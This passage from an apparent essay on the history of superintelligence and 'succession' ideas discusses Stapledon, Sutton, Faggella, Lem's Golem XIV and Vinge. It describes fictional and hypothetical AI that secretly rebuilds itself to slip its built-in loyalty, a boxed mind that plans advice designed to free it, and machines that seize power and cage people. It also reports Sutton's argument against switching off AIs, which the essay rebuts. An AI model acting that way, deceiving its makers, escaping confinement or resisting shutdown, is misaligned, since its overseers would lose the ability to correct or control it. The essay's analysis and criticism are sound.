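The view has become politically awkward. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic agree that humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Elon Musk still expects people to become "like pet Labradors", which recalls Butler's comparison of people to dogs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*, by TheZvi, Amodei argues that champions of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since antiquity. He says that even if they were right, people should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security, and that this applies equally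 to government by AI.

Amodei's argument applies to the zoo even if its keepers are kind. It is less decisive against Alexander's president, because people would have elected it knowing what it was. The difficult case is an election that voters cannot reverse. Alexander concedes that entrusting democracy to AI soldiers would be "more final" than entrusting it to human ones.

### Stapledon's Great Brains

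Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), published a year after Bernal's book, imagines giant-brained successors who are less reverent than Bernal's. It follows a long series of human species into the remote future. In the chapter *Man Remakes Himself*, the Third Men spend thousands of years trying to grow a super-brain. An early one, twelve feet across, goes mad and dies at age four. The first successful brain fills the pigeonholes of a concrete turret forty feet wide, with a pump for a heart and a room full of tubes for lungs.

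He gains power much as Bernal's scientists do, by giving excellent advice. His learned tutors become clerks and bottle-washers, running errands they do not understand and winning public respect because the errands are mysterious. He feels no affection for his people but manages them "like the skilful master of animals". After three thousand years he has about ten thousand others made, and the Third Men as a whole slowly become servants, almost without noticing.

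The Third Men revolt when the Brains order the slaughter of all useless animals. Farm workers refuse to supply the Brains with food, a strike that Butler's stokers never tried, and some of the Brains starve. But the Brains have secretly bred a race of telepathically controlled slaves, who kill everyone else except a few specimens kept in cages for experiments. Unlike the humans in Bernal's zoo, these captives know they are being kept.

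Stapledon's Brains then discover that they are no nearer to ultimate truth. After torturing the specimens for thousands of years, they realise that people value love, art and bodily life as clear-sightedly as they themselves value knowledge. They cannot share this insight because they lack the necessary bodies and lower brain tissues. This is a good objection to Bernal, who treats limbs as parasites on the mind. If only creatures with bodies can recognise some values, scientists who discard theirs may become cleverer but worse at judging what is worth doing, including what to do with everyone else. The Brains draw the right conclusion and design the Fifth Men, who have both bodies and better brains, and who eventually destroy the Brains.

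### Mind children

The Great Brains set out to make their own replacements because they thought it was the most fulfilling thing they could do. Some later writers have recommended that humanity do the same. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as children of human minds that would inherit our culture rather than our genes. They would work for people for a while and then set out on their own, while humans faded away like aged parents. Moravec also thought that people might join them by copying their minds into machines.

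An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares the promises of paradise made by Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to religious prophecies in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. The resemblance may explain some of their appeal, but it doesn't show that their predictions are wrong. A more serious difficulty with seeing the machines as our children is that parents do not normally love their children for replacing them. Human parents also already have human children, who would lose their places to the machines.

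The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that, in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it and to pass the resemblance on. AIs qualify because they inherit human culture. Hanson accepts that novels, computer viruses and pebbles knocked along by other pebbles qualify too. One reader answered that people rarely care about descendants as such; they care about particular people and about humanity. Hanson also says which descendants most deserve indulgence, and one of his conditions is that they do the least harm to other descendants, which AIs would fail if they pushed human children aside.

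### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), thinks that the handover is coming whether people like it or not. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
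2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that ordinary people will be succeeded either by AI or by augmented humans, as Bernal imagined. He calls this change the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life, because designed things will now design other things. He says people can choose to see their successors as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

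Patel accepted all four steps, perhaps too generously. The first shows that stopping would be difficult, but countries with no common view of the world have still agreed on some limits to weapons. The fourth holds fairly well between humans and other animals but rather badly among humans, whose rulers are seldom the most intelligent people. Patel's objection is still the important one, because it applies even if every step is true. He says that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would hand power to a generation of Nazis merely because they were family. He would want to know what a change would bring before supporting it, as a Russian who disliked the tsar might have before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton himself grants that succession could turn out well or badly, so its inevitability is not a reason to celebrate it.

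Sutton replies that most people have little influence over the world now, and that insisting the future go one's own way is a kind of entitlement. He also wants change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability, since people who cannot prevent a change have not volunteered for it.

He goes further in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), which quotes him as saying that the light of human understanding "can go on without meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that people with such views were "playing dice with humanity's future". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks what parent would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaved. Few would, but an AI, unlike a child, could kill everyone. If it is wrong to control such beings once they exist, that may be a reason not to make them yet.

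### Worthy successors

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella accepts that only some successors would be good enough. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he proposed at a 2025 symposium in San Francisco that advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor". This would be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* gives another of his definitions, in which the successor is cleverer, more capable and better at surviving than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" has greater moral value.

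The word "subsequently" needs an argument. Stapledon's Brains were highly capable but had little else of value, and a machine might outdo everyone at everything while feeling nothing. Faggella's own guests add conditions. The title of his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees makes stepping aside depend on whether the machines are conscious. In another interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that the successor be a wiser civilisation that uses AI, in which people could take part.

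Even with better conditions, somebody has to check whether a candidate meets them before handing over power that people may never get back. As a reader commented on *The memetics of AI successionism*, "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Faggella's test also relies on people's preferences, which a superintelligence might be able to change, and the docile nine-tenths in Bernal's scientific state would probably prefer their rulers too.

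## Stanisław Lem, 1973–1981: a machine that lectures humanity and then leaves

The supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* lectures people for some years and then leaves. It has no plans for them, unlike Bernal's successors, who might keep ordinary people in a zoo, or Stapledon's, who put them in cages. Lem, a Polish novelist with medical training, has the machine do most of the talking, so readers must work out much of the plot from its human editors' remarks.

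### A pretended academic book

Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, published in Polish in 1973, is a collection of introductions to books that do not exist. Lem promises "forewords followed by no words at all", but in the last item a lecture by the machine follows the foreword. According to *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts"; Bereś, 2015), the 1973 version of this item also had an introduction and instructions for visitors, which the 1981 book left out. The 1981 book added a second lecture and an afterword. The 1985 English translation contains all six parts.

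Together they are presented as a volume from Indiana University Press, dated 2047. Irving T. Creve, a scientist who worked with Golem at MIT, writes an admiring foreword. Thomas B. Fuller II, a retired general, writes a resentful introduction on behalf of the people who paid for the machine. Richard Popp, a former member of Creve's team, explains in the afterword that the book is eighteen years late and unfinished. Creve has died, and the third part, in which Golem was to speak about the world, is missing.

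Readers have reason to be wary of both men, because Creve is devoted to Golem and Fuller has a project to defend. Fuller insists that nobody in high office officially demanded Golem's destruction, and says the best proof is that Golem still exists. But Creve reports that somebody in the Pentagon ordered soldiers to dismantle Golem and the guards stopped them, so its survival doesn't prove Fuller's claim.

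### How $276 billion bought some philosophers

Creve's foreword is a mock history of an arms race. In the 1980s an American general proposes a single machine that would manage the country's military, economic and political position so well that no other country could overtake it, and Congress funds the project. Soviet scientists deny building one, but the Pentagon takes their denials and the lack of evidence as signs of great secrecy. Soon after 2000, engineers stop designing each new computer and let a federal network breed them at night, when traffic is low. The network produces sixty-five generations in barely a decade.

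The machines become more intelligent and less useful to the military. Golem VI beats a team of West Point's best graduates in a war game. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence, insults three members of a Senate commission, and is dismantled. Golem XIV tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines or in America's place in the world. Its intended replacement, Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"), receives nine months of education and then stops answering anyone. When another machine declares that geopolitics is nothing beside ontology, the study of what exists, a general tries to assault it. Creve concludes that the United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", "luminal" because they compute with light. The Pentagon permanently lends the two survivors, Golem XIV and Annie, to MIT.

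To keep their machines obedient, the designers built in loyalty as something like the sexual urge, which nobody can abolish by deciding to. They chose this over teaching a moral code because a person can change his opinions. A professor named Eldon Patch warned that a sufficiently intelligent machine could question any principle, and that if it could not defy an order openly it would find a way round it. Officials ridiculed him, and a machine of "unimpeachable morals" then passed every test. Golem proved Patch right by rebuilding itself without telling its makers. It later remarked to Congress that Daedalus had not told King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax either.

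Fuller answers the old objection that a lesser mind cannot assemble a greater one by saying that the builders needed to make only an embryo. He compares it to uranium, in which a chain reaction dies out below a critical mass and grows above it. Similarly, a thinking system's attempts to improve itself die out below a certain threshold and build on one another above it. This is a useful addition to Good's argument because it allows a machine to become more intelligent than its designers without any of them understanding how. On this account, the Pentagon was asking for a machine that had crossed the threshold but still behaved as if it had not.

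One of the witnesses at the inquiry says that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave, but a mind might be very capable and want nothing except to serve, like the willing slave that Vinge found in Asimov's robots. Intelligence does not reliably turn people from war to metaphysics either, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb showed. Lem's joke about generals relies on the assumption that intelligence has these effects, and the joke is good enough that a reader may not notice the assumption.

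### An audience with Golem

The instructions for visitors give Golem control of the conversation. Golem sees the guest list in advance and admits some people only if they keep silent. It may change the subject, ignore questions or end the session without explanation. Lights above the moderator's chair show how much of Golem is taking part, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. It composes an hour's speech in a few seconds, then plays it back slowly enough for people to follow.

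The scientists disagree about whether Golem is interested in people. Popp thinks it isn't, because it knows it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks people interest it greatly, but as a species. He says it cares more about how they resemble one another than about how they differ, and has no use for literature. He also admits to feeling gratitude and a personal attachment to Golem, "although I know how very little it thinks of both".

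Golem takes nothing from these people, who keep their governments, jobs and wars. Of the four kinds of exclusion, they have lost understanding and most of the machine's attention, but they still have power and work. In Bernal's zoo, by contrast, the keepers watch humans constantly and run everything. Golem's listeners are closer to the ants at the bottom of the garden, except that Golem has learned their language and tells them about its own concerns.

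### Organisms as messengers

In its first lecture, "About Man Threefold", Golem announces that it will finish what Darwin started. Darwin left humans first among the animals, and Golem tries to remove that distinction too, with three laws of evolution.

The first law is that "the meaning of the transmitter is the transmission". A body exists to pass on the genetic code. It protects the code, which would otherwise break down in the heat and motion of molecules, and the code outlasts it. Golem describes the code as a letter that nobody wrote and nobody will receive. The second law is that species come from mistakes. Copying is very nearly perfect, but the rare errors produced the whole tree of life.

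The third law, Golem's own contribution, is that organisms are less perfect than the genetic code that builds them. An alga turns sunlight directly into living matter, while an eagle, which people think superior, eats mice that eat plants. Golem argues that as bodies grew larger, evolution declined from using atomic physics to using pumps, levers and bellows, because any contraption that gets the code to the next generation survives natural selection. In Golem's account, the brain began as the code's overseer, keeping these unruly bodies in order, and human intelligence eventually exceeded those duties.

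Lem later claimed to have published the idea behind Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* three years before Dawkins. He had published it as an image, but the biologists W. D. Hamilton and George Williams had already done much of the theoretical work in the 1960s, and Dawkins built on them. The first two laws are close to what many biologists would accept, allowing for the rhetoric. Whether the third holds depends on what one measures. Plants and algae store only a few per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, and an eagle is poor at capturing light mainly because it evolved to catch prey.

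Even if all three laws were true, they would not show that human lives lack value. Golem more or less concedes this. It says that bad technology is not a moral evil, and that it too arose from an error, since its builders wanted a strategist. If a machine that came about by mistake can be worth something, so can the people listening to it. The lecture undermines a flattering story about where people came from, but their importance to one another doesn't depend on that story.

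### An intelligence that is nobody

A group of European philosophers visits Golem to ask why it calls itself Nobody yet says "I". Golem answers in the second lecture in the book, which is the forty-third of the series. It explains that it says "I" because people gave it a language with that pronoun, and that it is less like a particular body of water, such as the Amazon or the Baltic, than like water in general.

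The metaphor rests on an argument that in animals, self-preservation and individual character came first, and intelligence developed later to serve them. Intelligence can therefore exist without them, though the engineers who hoped to find a person inside their machine had assumed that the two go together. Golem could become a person if it liked, and it puts on a personality for conversation. But it thinks being a person permanently would lower its intellect, because a strong character is a set of fixed concerns that use up thought. It gives the example of someone so deep in a problem that he forgets himself for a while. Golem asks its listeners to imagine a far more intense form of that state, and concludes that "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it".

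The example proves less than Golem wants it to. A mathematician who has forgotten himself still cares about the theorem, and something made him choose that theorem over another. Golem cares about something too. Creve says that the only trait it shares with people is curiosity, which nothing can restrain. Curiosity made Bernal's scientists and Stapledon's Brains dangerous to everyone else. But Golem says that it does its research within itself, in a way that is neither quite thinking about a thing nor quite making it. It therefore doesn't need human specimens, and its listeners are safe partly because they don't interest it.

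Golem does not love humans either. It quotes Saint Paul's letter to the Corinthians, in which a man who has all knowledge but no love is "nothing", and says that Paul was describing Golem. It says it does not want love, which it considers one of the ways evolution controls living things. It claims to feel kindly toward people, but warns that there is nobody behind this good will. Khan later looked for ways to describe a superintelligence without human features, whereas Lem gives Golem a preacher's voice, some jokes and a touch of vanity, then has it explain that the voice is put on.

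### Zones of silence

Golem thinks that minds come in levels, with gaps between them that no gradual growth can cross. It calls the study of these levels toposophy, and explains them with a balloon:

1. Put the human brain at zero on a scale, with animals' brains below it. Then enlarge it, as if blowing up a balloon. At first its intelligence simply rises.
2. The balloon enters a layer of cloud, which Golem calls a zone of silence. The brain is now too large to work in the old way but cannot yet work in a new one, so it stops working.
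3. Natural evolution cannot carry a species through the cloud, because creatures whose brains have stopped working do not survive to have young. Crossing takes a complete rebuilding with help from outside.
4. Golem had nobody to help it, so it divided itself into a part that rebuilt and a part to be rebuilt. It also set an alarm to revive itself if the attempt failed. It found out afterward that the alarm could not have worked.
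5. Above the first zone of silence there is another, and then more. No mind can tell beforehand whether a path leads through the next one or ends inside it, because only a mind that is already on the far side could work that out.

Golem compares the levels to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate is carrying. There are also several ways through the zones, and some are traps. The factory rejected Golem XIII as schizophrenic, but it had started on a harder route, risen above its successor and become stuck. Other minds may get through one zone in a form that can never cross the next, much as insects developed external skeletons and have since evolved into little other than new kinds of insect.

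In Lem's version, a machine might surpass humanity, fail to cross the next gap and stay there for good, whereas Good's intelligence explosion has no such gaps. The machine's ascent could still end far above the human level, as could the S-shaped curve of Genewein and colleagues.

Golem explains the gaps by appealing to Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms that a procedure can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, although a stronger set can prove them. Golem believes that minds are related in a similar way. But Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from axioms, and it doesn't rule out finding a better brain by trial and error, which is how Golem says it got through. Golem also says that a precise proof exists for at least part of the theory, the impossibility of predicting every crossing, but its audience has to take its word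 for that.

### The mountain and the 135-year sentence

Creve's colleagues sometimes sensed that Golem was using only a little of its mind to answer them. One said that on such days they faced the Alps instead of the Himalayas. Golem opens its first lecture with a similar image, offering to climb slowly ahead of its listeners. Near the end it admits that the climb is not really possible, because they cannot reach its heights and it cannot wholly descend to them without losing what it wanted to convey.

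One might imagine a guide who has seen an unknown country from a mountain summit where his companions cannot breathe. He can come down and describe the country, but he cannot show it to them. If he says it has something like rivers and fields, they will picture their own valley, and the easier he makes his description to follow, the less they will learn about the country.

Another item in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a set of sample pages from an encyclopedia of the future, quantifies the difficulty. Golem mostly uses a language in which one short sentence would take about 135 years to say in any human language. Everything in it can in principle be translated, but people cannot shorten the translation by coining a word for the idea, because they would first need the full 135 years to understand it. A hundred and thirty-five people could each listen to a year of the translation, but none of them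 would hear the whole sentence.

Creve explains that a full record of what Golem says to the scientists at MIT would fill some 6,700 large pages, and that most of it is unsuitable for publication, either because it requires specialist knowledge or because nobody alive would understand it. The two published lectures leave out the most difficult parts but are still quite difficult.

Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* ("Reason Liberated: Golem XIV as an Example of the Technological Singularity"), reads the book as a picture of how an ordinary computer might develop into a conscious superintelligence. Borkowski, in *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Language and Text"), focuses more on how Golem speaks, and asks whether its use of old, imperfect forms such as the lecture and the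 sermon suggests that there are no better ones. If we take that question further, *Golem XIV* becomes a book about failed communication, in which a patient speaker fails to get the important part across to willing listeners. The two readings are compatible, since the singularity in Vinge's sense is also a limit on what people can understand.

### Three roads

Golem tells its listeners that they stand at a crossroads. They can let a higher intelligence give them the fruits of its knowledge, though not the knowledge itself, which will not fit into their heads. They would then become like children, "except that children grow into adults". They can instead rebuild themselves to follow that intelligence and so cease to be human, as Bernal's scientists did. They can also stay as they are, but Golem thinks they would then see their limits, feel like prisoners and despair.

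The machine expects people to take the second road, in steps so small that they will not mourn too deeply. In the later lecture it warns that they are drifting toward something like the first. They are surrounding themselves with artificial intelligence for comfort, it says, and if they continue for even a century they will be the stupidest part of their own equipment.

Golem dismisses the third road too quickly. Most people already know that they will never understand quantum field theory or read all the good books, and few of them feel imprisoned. They have friends, meals and gardens to attend to. Golem, whose only passion is curiosity, seems to project its own outlook onto humans when it assumes that anyone who notices a limit to their knowledge must find it unbearable.

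### Honest Annie and the flies

Golem explains itself to people, but Honest Annie, which Golem calls its cousin, has said nothing to them since its education ended. Annie stands one zone above Golem. Creve reports that Annie is the only being that seems to impress Golem, and that Golem's few attempts to contact it left Golem rather disappointed. Long after losing its electricity supply, Annie was still working as before, and Golem explains that Annie releases nuclear energy simply by thinking in the right way. When some of the audience begin to wonder whether Annie could do this at a great distance and on a large scale, Golem assures them that it could.

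They want to know why it does not. Golem will answer only for itself, "not being my cousin's press secretary", and elsewhere says that it learns no more from Annie's statements than from its own guesses. The only evidence that Annie is harmless is that it has not yet done any harm.

Creve also assures his readers that humanity is in no danger of a takeover by such machines, because Golem has no interest in power. Even if he is right, such machines could harm people without taking over. Golem says that a brain of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and that one of the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava. It expects a mind to leave the planet before growing that large, but nobody in the hall asks what would happen if one stayed too long.

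A machine that does not want to hurt people may still hurt them if it is indifferent to what happens to them. Creve has good evidence that Golem is not hostile, but he treats this as evidence that people are safe.

A man at a picnic waves away a fly. If it comes back he covers the food, and if it keeps coming back he rolls up his newspaper to swat it. He starts gently more because waving is the least trouble than out of mercy. He does not hate the fly or care why it came. People who set out to destroy a machine like Annie could expect much the same treatment. Their first attempts might merely go wrong, and those who persisted might die, though the machine was never hostile to them.

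An enemy would in some ways be easier to live with. People can bargain with an enemy, threaten him or surrender because he wants something from them, but they can do none of this with a being that wants nothing from them. They also cannot be sure of keeping out of its way, because they do not understand what it is doing and cannot tell which of their activities will disturb it.

Golem promises that a thinking machine like itself will not defend itself if people smash it. A machine that kept this promise would be safer than an indifferent one, but Annie has made no such promise.

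By the time of the last lecture, Golem has been speaking at MIT for six years, and the public has stopped worrying. Golem observes that sightseers no longer peer anxiously through the windows and that politicians have more pressing concerns. People have got used to the machines, although Golem is no weaker than before and Annie may be much stronger.

### Why Golem does not help, and why it goes

Golem imagines a child in the audience asking why it does not rush to help humanity. It replies that if it filled the solar system with particles that smothered every nuclear explosion, people would go back to older weapons. If it also abolished firearms, they would turn to genetic weapons, such as an airborne particle that does not harm the person who inhales it but damages his descendants, so that a state collapses after three or four generations without knowing it was attacked. To prevent that,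 Golem would have to forbid genetic engineering, including its cures, and eventually every possible discovery. It concludes that only a change in people could save them.

Golem's argument is a strong case against promising eternal peace, but a poor reason for doing nothing. A world without nuclear weapons might have smaller wars, and doctors set broken legs even though every patient eventually dies. Golem could also have cured some diseases during the period when it was lecturing. It seems to have other things to do, and its argument makes this lack of interest sound like a reasoned conclusion.

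In the last lecture, Golem speaks of its "approaching departure". It says that it has paused on a road that leads through it and beyond, and that Annie is preparing to travel further. It can only guess where the road goes. A growing mind might surround a star to use its energy, later shrink into something like a star itself, and finally collapse into a black hole, perhaps as a way out of the universe. Lem.pl, a website devoted to the author, calls Golem's departure from the human world "inexplicable".

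Departure is a convenient ending for a story about superintelligence because the writer doesn't have to describe what the machine does next, and the characters regain control of their planet. In Campbell's "The Machine", the machine leaves for the good of the people who depend on it. Golem's reasons have nothing to do with people, so its departure teaches them nothing. It also settles very little, since people still know how to breed such machines and a later one might stay. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), artificially intelligent operating systems also outgrow human company and leave together. Golem would have thought love a waste of its powers, but one of these systems, Samantha, tells the man she is leaving that she loves him.

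In his comment on the book, Lem says that its views are generally his own, enlarged as if by a projector, and that he is a misanthrope, but less of one than Golem. He stands by Golem's account of the accidental origin of humans, but does not share its opinion that human emotions and the morality of the Gospels are superfluous. He denies ever having recommended that people abandon being human, which he thinks nobody could seriously propose. He adds that the machine's parting from humanity should be taken with tongue in cheek.

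## Vernor Vinge, 1986–1993: why writers could not describe what comes next

Lem let a superhuman machine talk for most of a book, then had it admit that the important part could not be put into human language. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, thought the difficulty began with the author. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, prepared for a NASA symposium, he argued that writers cannot work out what beings much cleverer than themselves would do, and so cannot say what would happen in a world run by such beings. He had already built *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) around this problem by having the singularity take place while all the characters are away.

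### An opaque wall

Vinge was describing a problem in his own trade, "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out the consequences of a technology honestly. They could once set their wildest results millions of years in the future, as Stapledon did. Now, Vinge wrote, their most careful extrapolations led within a few decades to minds greater than human, and they could extrapolate no further. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". Humans could no longer plausibly run a galactic empire, or even an interplanetary one.

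Writers hit this wall because they have to decide what each character does. If a character is looking for the best way out of a difficulty, the author has to find it first, so an author would need a superhuman mind to find everything a superhuman character would. An author might manage one such character by keeping it offstage. But once such minds make the discoveries, run the companies and settle the wars, everybody else's story depends on what they do, which the author doesn't know.

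Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. According to *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), it first described functions that go to infinity, then the centres of black holes, where the known laws of physics break down, and then Vinge's breakdown of foresight. Enthusiasts later brought the infinities back in their graphs, but Vinge's version doesn't require hyperbolic growth, only minds better than the ones making the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, recalls in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he found the idea in a library copy of one of Vinge's books and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

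Good had already argued that machines would design better machines. Vinge adds an evolutionary reason to expect the change to be fast. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection works, so a great many die first. People can try things out in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times quicker. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals. This comparison slightly overstates what thinking can do. Mental trials depend on a good model of the world, and improving that model usually takes experiments, which are limited by how fast cells grow, weather changes and building permits are approved.

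Vinge lists three routes to a superhuman successor besides the computer: a network that "wakes up" together with its users, a link between person and machine so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He had hoped that improving people would be safer than building machines, because people could then take part, but after looking over his own proposals he was no longer sure. One of his early readers pointed out that the first improved individuals would be a rather sinister elite, which was also Bernal's worry. Vinge added that a creature designed from nothing might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

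### Running a dog's mind at high speed

Vinge distinguishes two ways of being more intelligent than a human. In the first, which he calls weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind runs faster. He uses this idea to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. If one of them spent a minute considering your last message, you would have nearly two years to plan the next. Eventually you would think of helpful advice that would also set you free. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but the mind would experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years.

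Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a different kind of mind, not just a faster one. He imagined a dog that thought thousands of times faster and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not. The dog would also need cleverer wiring. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about faster minds, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

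The sentence in Lem's imaginary encyclopedia shows the difference between weak and strong superhumanity. It takes 135 years to say in a human language, but a human mind running a million times faster could hear all of it in about seventy-one minutes. Weak superhumanity is enough if the only difficulty is length, but if the listener still has no idea what the sentence means, the speaker was strongly superhuman.

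Vinge's dog example is persuasive because everyone agrees that dogs' minds are limited, but it shows a gap below humans, and his argument depends on one above them. Unlike dogs, people can write an idea down and correct it later, and with paper, colleagues and enough time they can follow arguments far too long for one person to hold in mind. Damien Sullivan, who took part in a 1998 email discussion of Vinge's essay, observed that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Perhaps there is only one gap of this kind, humans have already crossed it, and more capable minds would differ from ours only in speed, memory and patience.

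A dog doesn't notice that it lacks language, and people would not notice if they lacked something comparable. Vinge says that it is hard to describe strong superhumanity precisely. He would have to say this whether he was right or wrong, so it is not evidence for his view.

Vinge guesses that strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thinks such a world would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, lasting minds that can share only a little at a time. For example, if someone made a promise and then merged with three other people, it isn't clear who would have to keep it.

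### What would be left for people

Even in Vinge's best case, some people stay as they are. He hopes that humans will become their own successors and that the successors' memory of their origins will soften any injustice. They would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". This is close to Bernal's zoo and open to the same objection, that people's contentment would depend on a deception.

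Vinge thought some outcomes might be more frightening than extinction, and he asked his audience to consider how people treat animals. A superhuman world might still have plenty of uses for minds of about human ability, built into devices or doing one narrow job inside a larger mind. Some would be so single-minded that in 1993 they would have been in a mental hospital, and these might be the nearest thing to humans left. They would have work, so they would not be complete bystanders, but nobody would have asked them whether they wanted to do it.

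Vinge counters this with a rule he remembered from Good, though he could not find where Good had published it: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He calls it a wonderful, paradoxical idea and reports that most of his friends don't believe in it, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. A man who spares a mouse gets nothing back from the mouse. He might gain if a being as far above him as he is above the mouse were watching and cared whether he was consistent, but he has no evidence of that. The rule may still be right, since people follow other moral rules without gaining from them.

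### The dates

The science writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts because they had been promising success within thirty years for three decades. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and admitted that estimates of the brain's computing power differed enormously. If single neurons did more computing than most people supposed, the computers of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and the singularity might never come.

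As of December 2026, about four years of the window remain. AI models have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. They are still worse than human experts at some tasks, such as judging which of two safety research proposals is better, and people still decide what the laboratories build. The event as Vinge defined it has not happened, but 2030 no longer looks like an eccentric guess.

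He also named symptoms to watch for: automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He said that ideas took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing but only about eighteen months by 1993, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He told Salon (1999) that the people building the technology had by then absorbed science fiction's habits of thought, which made it very hard for a writer to keep ahead of them. In a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) predicted that as the singularity approached, programming would come to resemble teaching, and the resulting software would waste far more computing power than even the worst programmers of the day did. Both predictions fairly describe how companies now train large language models.

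Vinge was more cautious in the 2005 talk than in the essay. He warned his listeners against accepting "a single grand projection" and gave them four scenarios. In one, the world's semiconductors fail and civilisation collapses as a result. In another, hardware stops improving and programmers spend for ever patching old software. He thought the singularity was the most likely non-disastrous future.

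*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places such speculation on the border between what the philosopher Karl Popper called technological prediction and what he attacked as prophecy. Roughly, a technological prediction is about what will follow if people do something, while a prophecy is about what will happen whatever they do. Vinge's essay contains both. He writes that if the singularity can happen it will, because any country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also writes that people are the initiators, that small things set off avalanches, and that a nudge at the right moment might lead to a better outcome. Nobody can choose a good nudge without some idea of its effects, so Vinge must have thought that people could foresee at least a little of what lies beyond the singularity.

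### Predicting a chess master

A beginner playing a chess master cannot predict the master's moves but can predict fairly confidently who will win. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, generalizes this in its article *Vinge's Principle*. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by copying it. So people who build a machine that plays better than they do cannot predict its moves without help. As they grow more confident in the machine, they become less sure of its next move but more certain of the result.

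It is possible to have one of these two kinds of knowledge without the other. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is, and a second machine then picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her predictions for any single move are the same for both machines, but she expects Deep Blue to win and the second machine to lose to any decent player. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she suspects that the move has a strength she missed, whereas she assumes that an unlikely move from the second machine is a blunder.

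One reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. They could in theory, but the principle is about predicting moves in time for the prediction to be useful. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation.

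Predicting the winner takes more knowledge than it seems to. The spectator knows the rules, that Deep Blue's goal is checkmate, and that it will act only through moves on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but can be quite sure that it won't knock over the pieces. A superintelligence acting in the world would not be limited to a known set of moves, and people may not know its goal.

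In 1998, Hanson invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open email discussion followed. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reported that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked the word. In a message collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson cried "Uncle" and complained that this seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

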